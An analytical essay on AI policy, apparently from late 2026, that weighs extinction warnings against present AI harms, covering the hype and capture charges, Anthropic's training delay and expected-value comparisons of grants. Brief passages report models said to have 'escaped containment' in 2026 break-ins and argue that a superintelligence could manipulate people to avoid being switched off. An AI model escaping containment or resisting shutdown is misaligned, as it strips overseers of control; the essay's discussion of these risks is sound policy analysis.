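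None of this obviously set back action on present harms, mainly because so little was under way. Congress was not about to pass a law on biased hiring when Coxon resigned. Its most important recent law on an AI harm, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and requires websites to remove them. It passed almost unanimously, two years after extinction had become a familiar topic in Washington. A smaller loss is more plausible. Congressional staff spent hours drafting safety bills that autumn and might otherwise have spent some of them on privacy or data centres, but there is no record of whether they would have.

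The next Congress will be a better test. Democrats won large majorities in both houses in November, and winning candidates had campaigned on both kinds of concern. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposed a public "AI dividend" and a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models. Marwick wants the new majority to pass a comprehensive privacy law, strengthen regulators and give researchers access to companies' data, none of which depends on whether AI might go rogue.

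Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House, among other subjects (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They can't hold hearings on everything at once. If they spend the spring questioning executives about extinction and never get to surveillance, that would be much better evidence that the fear displaces attention from present harms than anything in the record so far.

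## Whether talk of extinction serves the AI companies

Many critics think that executives' warnings of extinction help their own companies. They make three charges. The hype charge is that the warnings advertise the product and attract investment. The capture charge is that they let companies shape regulation in their own favour. The deflection charge is that they shift blame away from companies for harm already done. Someone can accept one of these charges and reject the others.

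In his September article, Marcus accused both the companies and the people who fear AI of hype. He thinks a decade of doom talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone announces that AI will kill everyone. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) calls this "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. A machine that could end the human race sounds worth a very large share of society's money.

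Ball is more concerned with who counts as an expert. He complains that journalists hardly asked what Coxon and Hubinger were in a position to know, and assumed that the people who make a technology must understand it best. He thinks the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, complain that policymakers are falling for Big Tech's own story. They see doomers and boosters as alike, since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable and will turn out well if people handle it properly.

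If Ball and Bender are right, a company can get a law it likes without misleading anyone, because legislators will ask its engineers what the problem is and the engineers will sincerely describe one that only engineers can solve. The charge of regulatory capture also has supporters on the right. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

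Lennard finds talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for companies that would rather not discuss known harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the executives spoke up just as left and right were both turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from the classroom.

### Belief, benefit and truth

None of these critics' arguments depends on the executives lying. Lennard says it doesn't matter what they believe. Seymour doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith, Marcus thinks at least some companies mean what they say, and Ball suspects the industry's leaders now believe their own myth. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt", and he gave up equity, which is decent evidence that he meant it.

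Talk of extinction can serve AI companies even when the people warning of it are sincere. A roofer who honestly thinks your roof is about to collapse still gets paid for the repair. Companies may also promote people whose honest beliefs happen to be good for business.

Nor does the benefit show that the warning is false, because the roof may really be about to collapse. The roofer's interest only makes his word worth less as evidence. The standard rule for updating a probability shows by how much:

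odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't).

A profit motive can make AI companies' warnings of extinction nearly worthless as evidence, but a warning shouldn't lower your estimate of the danger unless companies are less likely to warn when the danger is real than when it isn't. To take invented numbers, suppose you put the danger at 5% before hearing from the companies. If they would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, their warning should raise your estimate to about 14%. If warnings were so profitable that companies would issue them 80% of the time even without any danger, your estimate should rise only to 5.6%. Lowering it below 5% would normally require an argument against the danger itself.

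Because AI executives may benefit from talk of extinction, it makes sense to consult people outside the companies. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were academics, politicians or philanthropists without the executives' potential self-interest. Futrelle, writing for a left-wing magazine critical of Silicon Valley, also took the danger seriously. Marcus, Ball and Bender are independent of the companies too, and they reach the opposite conclusion. So there are informed people on both sides even if the companies' own statements are ignored.

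The AI companies have spread the fear that machines will take control very effectively, but they didn't invent it. Ball might answer that the outsiders learned the story from the industry, though he himself traces it to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control.

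People with no stake in a company can still have other interests in the debate. Marcus estimates that people who fear extinction have raised close to a billion dollars for their cause, and perhaps more. Critics also have books to sell, and Bender and colleagues put their own first on the reading list they offer anxious readers.

### Investment

The charge of hype is most convincing when applied to how the companies began. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Amodei similarly says Anthropic grew out of the idea that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. Without this fear, two of today's leading companies might not exist, or might have found it harder to recruit.

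The argument that fear of extinction attracts investment is less convincing for the hundreds of billions of dollars that came later. ChatGPT is a likelier cause of that investment. The leading companies' revenue has grown fast enough to interest investors even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Investors have also backed people who reject the fear. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world under Jensen Huang, who dismisses the extinction figures. Marcus could reply that the fear makes all AI look more powerful and so helps everyone who sells it. That may be partly true, but nobody has measured how much of the investment it explains.

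On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD fell 4%, and the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Lennard mentions the fall, which seems at first sight to refute the hype charge, but she still thinks the people who profit from AI and from investment in AI safety are likely to be much the same.

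But the fall is a poor test, because Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded. Investors were also reacting to a proposal to slow down, whereas Coxon's warning had been public for most of a week. The journalist Eva Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, adds that oil had passed $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and investors expected interest rates to rise again. Any of these could have pushed shares down.

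She also reports that shares in the companies that buy the chips rose that morning. Alphabet, which owns Google, gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought a slowdown would let such companies stop building data centres and collect the returns on the ones they already have. Another analyst, Dan Ives, doubted that spending was in danger, since Meta and others could use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also pointed out that China wasn't slowing down. Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had raised $5 billion over the same weekend.

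The simple version of Marcus's claim, that every scream brings in billions, doesn't fit what happened that Monday very well. But if Luria's reasoning is right, some large AI companies could profit from a slowdown even without hype.

### Lobbying

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. A large company can do this by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, as Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. It can also get weak rules adopted in place of strong ones.

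Most of the AI industry has opposed the bills inspired by fear of extinction, which it would be expected to support if it were using that fear to obtain expensive rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but a month later Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied European officials to make the AI Act less strict. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group that raised more than $100 million to oppose state regulation of AI.

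Anthropic is the main exception. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after getting the bill softened, endorsed California's later law on safety plans, and in February 2026 gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Sacks's charge could therefore apply to Anthropic, and the best way to judge it is to ask whom the company's proposals would hurt.

In November Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Large companies could afford the paperwork more easily than small ones, so these duties might suit Anthropic. But he also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to improve later models. The delay would hurt the leading company most, and that is often Anthropic. He would also let the government block a company from training or releasing a model.

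In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports the proposed assessments, tests and evaluators, and would make the waiting period longer. He works for the AI Futures Project, which doesn't sell AI. His support is fairly good evidence that the proposals would do more than protect Anthropic from competition, because he wants stricter rules than Anthropic does.

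Capture by weak rules fits OpenAI better, since the company has often combined general warnings with opposition to specific laws. After September the United States had only a voluntary accord. Marcus, who doubts that AI will cause extinction but wants strong regulation, thinks this kind of self-policing is inadequate (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The accord left companies a lot of freedom. But Altman had said he would welcome federal safety requirements, and Trump rejected them, so the president's opposition explains the result better than capture does.

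Ball and Bender's point about expertise still holds, because companies can lose every vote and still decide what the argument is about. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna complained that leading Democrats had responded to voters' rejection of data centres by getting closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" groups. The witness lists for the next Congress's hearings will be a decent test. If most witnesses on surveillance and jobs also come from AI companies, Bender will have a strong case.

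### Blame

Lennard is right that a warning about the future is convenient for AI companies. An executive who says AI might one day kill everyone admits nothing a court could use, whereas one who says the company's chatbot harmed a particular child may lose a lawsuit. Her argument from timing is weaker. Anger about data centres had been growing all year, so almost any date in 2026 would have looked suspicious, and the September warnings began with an employee attacking his own company.

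Swoboda and colleagues find little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. They note that when Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite a complaint that year in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's employment agreements kept staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. They conclude that OpenAI was trying to restrict talk of harm rather than exploit it. That conclusion goes too far, because a company can publicise a vague danger while suppressing evidence of a specific one, which is roughly what Lennard would expect.

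The break-ins of 2026 are a better test, because a company could excuse itself by saying that its model went rogue. Bender and colleagues recommend Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, which disputes that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". But Anthropic at first blamed its own operations more than its models, contrary to the charge of deflection, and OpenAI published a good deal about its own mistakes. Neither company escaped blame, since the Federal Trade Commission later subpoenaed both.

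This is some evidence against deflection as a deliberate strategy, but it doesn't show whether ordinary readers blame a company less when they hear that its AI went rogue.

### The slowdown

Issuing a warning requires little sacrifice, so the best evidence about the companies' motives should come from what they gave up. On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would give customers less for their money. The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day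 it appeared.

The plaintiffs object to private arrangements between rivals, not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear, and says AI "could kill us all" if such arrangements control its safety. The suit is therefore closer to the capture charge than to the hype charge.

An agreement to slow down could suit the companies, because each would save money without falling behind. But there may have been no such agreement. Luria said at the time that nobody had announced a halt to training, and that until they did, they weren't slowing down. Amodei had also openly asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, which someone hiding an agreement would be unlikely to do. Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before starting work on safety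 helps the plaintiffs slightly more. A waiver may be hard to get, since Trump has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Anthropic then slowed down unilaterally. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months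 apart.

Lifland thinks it will make very little difference. He used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the median effect of this delay and of two versions of the waiting period. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

| Step | Estimated median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
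| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research, about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week delay postpones dangerous AI so little largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company should have better methods when training starts. A waiting period postpones it more because it keeps each new model from speeding up work on the next. All these figures are very uncertain, and Lifland suspects that two to three days is slightly too low. But even if the true figure were a week, most of the six weeks would not affect when dangerous AI arrives. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about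 twice as fast as a year earlier.

Commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. That could be a bigger sacrifice than the delay.

Investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising a record $81 billion. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), from the Korean site iNews24, reported that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding $190 billion to its value. This is the best single fact for the hype charge, since a company said its technology needed more care and became far more valuable within hours.

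The shares may have risen for other reasons. They had been below their offer price the week before, so bargain hunters were probably buying. The whole market was also up, with Alphabet gaining 7.4%. Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in some encryption technology, which may have impressed investors more than the delay did. Still, some analysts thought the delay had made the company look more trustworthy. That view fits Amodei's long-standing argument that responsible behaviour attracts staff and customers and so pushes rivals to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top".

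This makes it difficult to infer motives from the slowdown. A sacrifice is convincing when the company loses something by it, but Lifland estimates that the slowdown set Anthropic back a few days, and its share price didn't visibly suffer. Still, Amodei couldn't have known that the shares would jump, and a company that cared only about hype could have issued another warning and trained the model on time.

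### Why build it at all?

Other critics accuse the companies of taking their own warnings too lightly. In a June 2023 interview carried by CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), Marcus asked the people who had signed the extinction statement, "why are you working on this at all?" Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* makes the same objection in its title. Together with the charge of hype, this objection implies that executives are misleading the public if they don't believe the warnings and gambling with other people's lives if they do.

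Amodei answers that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it matters who builds it and how. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without Anthropic. If its example makes other companies careful enough to lower the risk to 9%, Anthropic is doing the world a great service, even though it is building something dangerous. But if competition from Anthropic makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 11%, it should close. Nobody can measure which is true. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy.

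Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful building will turn out well. The industry's history gives further reason to doubt it. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they turned one leading company into three, all under pressure to keep up with one another.

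This criticism increasingly comes from people who share Anthropic's fears. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China. He therefore accepts a version of the argument that someone worse might get there first, but he thinks the companies should try much harder to avoid a race before using it to justify moving fast.

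Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The people who would have to reach that conclusion now run a company worth $1.42 trillion, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the evidence too.

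## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against harms already happening

A foundation with $10 million to give away could pay for research on keeping advanced AI under control or for legal and technical help for victims of sexual deepfakes. To decide how to divide the money, it needs to know how much the money would change in each case. Extinction is obviously the larger problem, but that doesn't settle the choice, because $10 million won't solve either one.

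The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The marginal expected value of a grant is how much the grant raises that total. Economists call judging a grant by this difference thinking at the margin.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented except the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion. If the research grant lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 100,000, from 5% to 4.999%, it would save 82,000 lives in expectation. If it lowered the chance by only one in 100 million, it would save 82. The expected benefit is a thousand times larger in the first case, even though the danger starts at 5% in both.

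Suppose the other grant would spare 5,000 people from sexual deepfakes. Comparing the two grants requires judging how bad that experience is. If fifty such cases are as bad as one death, the grant does as much good as saving 100 lives. That is more than the weaker version of the research would achieve and far less than the stronger one would. The two grants are equal when the research cuts the risk by one in 82 million. Someone who thinks ten cases are as bad as one death would put the break-even point at about one in 16 million. So a fivefold disagreement about the harm matters much less than a thousandfold uncertainty about what the research achieves.

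Nobody has measured how much AI safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Researchers can test whether a technique makes a model deceive people less often, but they can't test whether a grant prevents extinction, because they can't observe what would have happened without it. The research could even have a negative effect if it made AI easier to sell and so brought the danger sooner.

The size of the danger limits how many lives we can expect to save by reducing it. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. If he is right, removing the danger completely would save only about 820 lives in expectation. At a risk of 10%, it would save about 820 million. But even then, the next grant might not do much good, since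 a danger may be large precisely because nobody knows how to reduce it.

"82,000 lives in expectation" is also easy to misread. It means the research has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone, and otherwise makes no difference to whether people survive. The deepfake grant almost certainly helps somebody. Many donors would care about this difference, which expected value doesn't reflect.

The example leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour the research, possibly by an enormous factor. It also covers only a single grant. The first few million dollars in a neglected field usually achieve more than the next few, so a donor with a larger budget may do best to fund both.

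### Attempts at a real estimate

The economist Charles Jones has tried to answer the marginal question for a whole country. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a person who cares only about people alive today and divides income between consumption and reducing a single future risk of extinction. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies

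*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 for η and 1% for δ. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times average yearly consumption, so *V* is 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, the share of its GDP that a country should spend on reducing the risk.

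In Jones's full model, the best level of spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. This assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that one year's entire GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, because the danger was small or spending did too little to reduce it. It would also be zero if spending were a fifth as effective as he assumes in the main case.

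Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly how much should be spent on AI safety, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That seems right if safety spending works even moderately well, which he assumes in his model. He also weighs safety against ordinary consumption, such as cars and holidays, not against help for people AI is already harming. A country that accepted his figures could pay for both safety and that help by consuming less.

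*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even if the risk of catastrophe is only 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to remove it completely. Since nobody can offer complete safety, the figure is a good measure of how much is at stake but doesn't help much in deciding how to spend the next $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley make a more practical proposal in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save an expected 181,500 American lives. If each life is valued at $7 million and future benefits are discounted by 7% a year, the benefit to Americans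 alone is worth $646 billion.

The 0.1 points are Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so we can conclude little from the result about AI in particular. Passing a cost-benefit test means only that a programme is worth more than it costs, and work on present harms might pass by a wider margin.

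### Probabilities without a track record

Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction by AI from millions of past cases, as insurers do with car crashes, or by calculating a path, as astronomers do with asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement. They accept that firm evidence might come too late, but governments have to set priorities, which is why they spend little on preventing an alien invasion.

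Price answers that the difference from familiar risks is one of degree. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, nobody had run large statistical trials of shuttle launches. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about one in 100. NASA still had to decide whether to launch. A ministry that spends nothing on AI catastrophe has also made a decision based on a guess about the probability, even if nobody has written the guess down.

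Rough judgements are unavoidable, but multiplying them may not be a good way to decide. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 99% chance that its research grant would cut the risk by one in 100 million, and a 1% chance that it would cut it by one in 100,000. The expected saving is about 900 lives, and some 820 of them come from the figure it thinks is almost certainly wrong. Whenever guesses differ by factors of a thousand, the most hopeful one largely determines the average.

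The foundation can more safely work backwards from the break-even point and ask whether there is any good reason to think the research would cut the risk by more than one in 82 million. That is still a hard question, but experts can argue about it without pretending to know the exact figure.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

If only the product of probability and loss matters, even a very unlikely loss can outweigh everything else if it is large enough. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can raise the promised reward until handing over your wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

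A similar problem arose when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of how a court should handle a request to stop the machine, multiplies $5 million by the number of people alive and finds the result "extremely unfavorable" to particle accelerators. The world had about 6.8 billion people then, so even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would have counted as a cost of $34 billion.

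Counting future generations makes the problem far worse. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times as many as it would end. If those lives count, even the weaker research grant would save 820 million lives in expectation, and no work on deepfakes could compete. The paper also questions whom this loss would harm, since people who never exist can't miss anything, and suggests that policy follow whatever view of future lives most people hold.

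Price thinks Pascal's mugging has little to do with AI, because the probabilities that experts give for disaster are "very far from tiny". But even if the chance of disaster is 5%, a single grant might change it by only one in 100 million. A better answer is that small contributions add up. If $10 billion of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, each $10 million would lower it by an average of one in 100,000. Funding research for so small a reduction is no more suspicious than voting in an election, provided that the $10 billion would have that effect.

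Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their main calculation. They think that if governments followed the longtermist argument, which treats the loss of those generations as overwhelming, they would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and that no democratic government could keep that up. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits this spending because it values safety at what people alive now would pay for it. That protects public budgets rather well, but it doesn't restrain a private donor who accepts the longtermist premise and doesn't answer to voters.

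### What the totals leave out

Counting lives leaves out who suffers and who is to blame. When police arrest the wrong woman because of a false face match, they owe her compensation and a better procedure, even if the same money would save more people elsewhere. A driver who runs somebody over can't refuse to pay the hospital bill by arguing that a charity would make better use of the money.

The argument for addressing present harms first seems right for those responsible for them. A state should repair the harm its own police and welfare systems do before it compares good causes, and a company should do the same for customers it has harmed. The argument is weaker for a foundation that has harmed nobody and is choosing where to help.

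People who fear a catastrophe can also appeal to justice. If a company exposes everyone to a 5% chance of death without asking them, it is already wronging them, even if the catastrophe never happens. This is roughly what Coxon meant by "gambling with our lives". Most of the people exposed live in countries with no say over what American companies build, and many are poor.

A subtler argument depends on how much each person has at stake. The stronger research grant lowers everyone's chance of death by one in 100,000, which hardly anyone would notice, while the deepfake grant spares 5,000 people something terrible. Some philosophers think we should compare such claims person by person instead of adding them up, which favors the deepfake grant. Critics usually reply that this approach would also rule out many ordinary safety policies, since a guard rail lowers each driver's risk only slightly.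 But guard rails across a country will almost certainly save somebody, whereas the research will most likely save nobody. Reasonable people can disagree about how much that difference matters, and calculating expected value doesn't settle the disagreement.

The weighing also depends on who does it. Lennard complains that technology executives get rich while the debate is confined to an AI apocalypse or an AI paradise. Executives, large donors and senior officials seldom have to worry about a false face match or a $21 rise in the electricity bill, but they would die along with everyone else if humanity went extinct. This probably affects which dangers seem urgent to them.

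They can still be right about the probability of extinction, so the complaint matters most for judgements that evidence can't settle, such as how many deepfake cases are as bad as one death. A foundation's trustees are badly placed to choose that number, but they could ask people who have been targeted by deepfakes.

### Mars, aliens and lead time

Timing matters too, because the victims of deepfakes need help now, while research on rogue AI might be able to wait. Ng used Mars to make this point in the 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that a colony there might be overcrowded and dying of pollution in hundreds of years, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to do anything useful about it. He worried more about job losses. Stanford GSB (2017)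 reported that he repeated the comparison and complained that hype about evil AI was whitewashing job displacement.

The best-known opposing analogy slightly predates Ng's. It appeared in The Independent in May 2014, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, humanity would not just reply "OK, call us when you get here", yet they thought the world was treating AI more or less that way.

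*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply to the Mars comparison, which is that nobody is seriously trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending vast sums on making AI more capable. On this view, a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Ng's reasoning was sound if AGI was hundreds of years away, but most forecasts now put it within fifty. The alien analogy also has weaknesses, since it assumes that the aliens are certainly coming and doesn't show what preparations would work against them. Ng's doubt about how to do anything useful was therefore his stronger argument. Michael Littman, another computer scientist, made the same point in 2015 when he compared work on AGI safety to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. By 2026, however,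 researchers had relevant AI systems to study, including some that had already failed.

Early work helps most when the work is slow and more money later can't speed it up. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and most of its duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. Training researchers and negotiating treaties are also slow. Early work can also matter because there may not be a later opportunity. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the argument that people can always switch off a dangerous superintelligence, because it could probably manipulate people and find resources without their help. If they are right, the useful opportunities to intervene come before the system exists.

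Early work is wasted when AGI turns out to be nothing like the systems people studied, or when later researchers with better tools could have done the same work in a week. In those cases, people already harmed by AI have gone without help for no benefit.

Jones's model shows how lead time affects spending. All three rows start from a risk of 1%.

| Years until the danger arrives | Best yearly spending | Total, in years of GDP | Risk that remains |
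|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.9% of GDP | 0.8 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 15.8% of GDP | 1.6 | 0.67% |
| 20 | 10.2% of GDP | 2.0 | 0.62% |

With more time, a country can spend less each year and still remove more of the danger. But the model treats a dollar spent in any year as equally effective, which is unlikely when nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like.

If AGI is five years away, money should go to people who already understand current models and to rules that can take effect quickly. A student who starts a doctorate now would finish at about the time AGI arrived. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar point against Amodei. He wanted to begin with transparency laws and use what they revealed to write stricter ones, although he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away.

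The case for starting early is probably strongest if AGI is twenty years away. That leaves time for students, institutions and treaties to make a difference, and some of what researchers learn from today's models should still apply by then.

If AGI is fifty years away, Ng's advice looks much better. Most technical work on present models would be obsolete by then, and the people whom AI harms now can't wait fifty years. It would still make sense to maintain a small research field and to start work on agreements that take decades.

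Nobody knows which of these futures is coming, so each should count in proportion to its probability. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the stronger research grant would work only in that case, its expected benefit would fall from 82,000 lives saved to 16,400. But preparing for an early arrival deserves more than a fifth of the present effort, because there will be other chances to prepare if AGI comes late.

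### A low bar for inquiry

Price's main argument is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it, a principle he calls "big bang, low bar". Criminal courts similarly put the burden of proof on the prosecution, because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. With extinction, wrongly dismissing the danger is the far worse mistake, so the burden falls on those who want to dismiss it.

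Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. The comparison is loose, since it isn't clear whether one flight corresponds to one AI model, one year or the whole development of AGI.

Ng's estimate of the danger over a century is also one in 10 million. If that figure were certain, AI would just about meet the standard. But suppose there is a 1% chance that he is wrong and the true risk is 10%, as Hinton thinks it might be. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, ten thousand times Ng's figure. To dismiss the danger, Ng would have to be almost certain that Hinton and many other experts are mistaken. In September 2026 he still called the warnings "much more science fiction than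 science", but a confident opinion is not enough to meet that standard.

This is a convincing case for having competent people test the models, examine the arguments and find out whether the danger is real. Such an inquiry would cost little compared with the possible loss, and it could save money if it showed that there was little to fear.

Price's argument doesn't support any particular budget or safety measure, because a danger can be well above the threshold while a given grant does nothing to reduce it. The argument also doesn't put AI ahead of other dangers, since engineered pandemics and nuclear war meet the same threshold. And it gives no reason to stop work on present harms.

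Thorstad thinks the unprecedented political concern about extinction needs a correspondingly strong argument, which he has not found, and that doubts about speculative threats make work on poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive. Although this seems to contradict the previous view, the two are compatible if responses that require greater sacrifices also require stronger evidence. A $10 million inquiry is justified if informed people can't rule out the danger. Spending 8% of GDP, or giving up medicines that advanced AI might have discovered, would require good evidence that the danger is real and that the remedy works.

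## Whether present and future dangers call for the same remedies

A foundation choosing between research on controlling AI and help for deepfake victims faces a trade-off because each grant serves only one cause. A measure that serves both would leave much less to argue about. Several writers think many such measures exist, and some critics add that dealing with familiar problems would also be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The remedies do overlap, but not enough to support that last claim.

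### The case for overlap

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it is a mistake to treat present and future concerns as disconnected. Today's research, policies and collaborations could shape later systems, so people worried about those systems have reason to care about present work. People who work on privacy or bias could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who focus on long-term risks. This argument gives each group a reason to read the other's work, but it doesn't show that the same law would address both sets of concerns.

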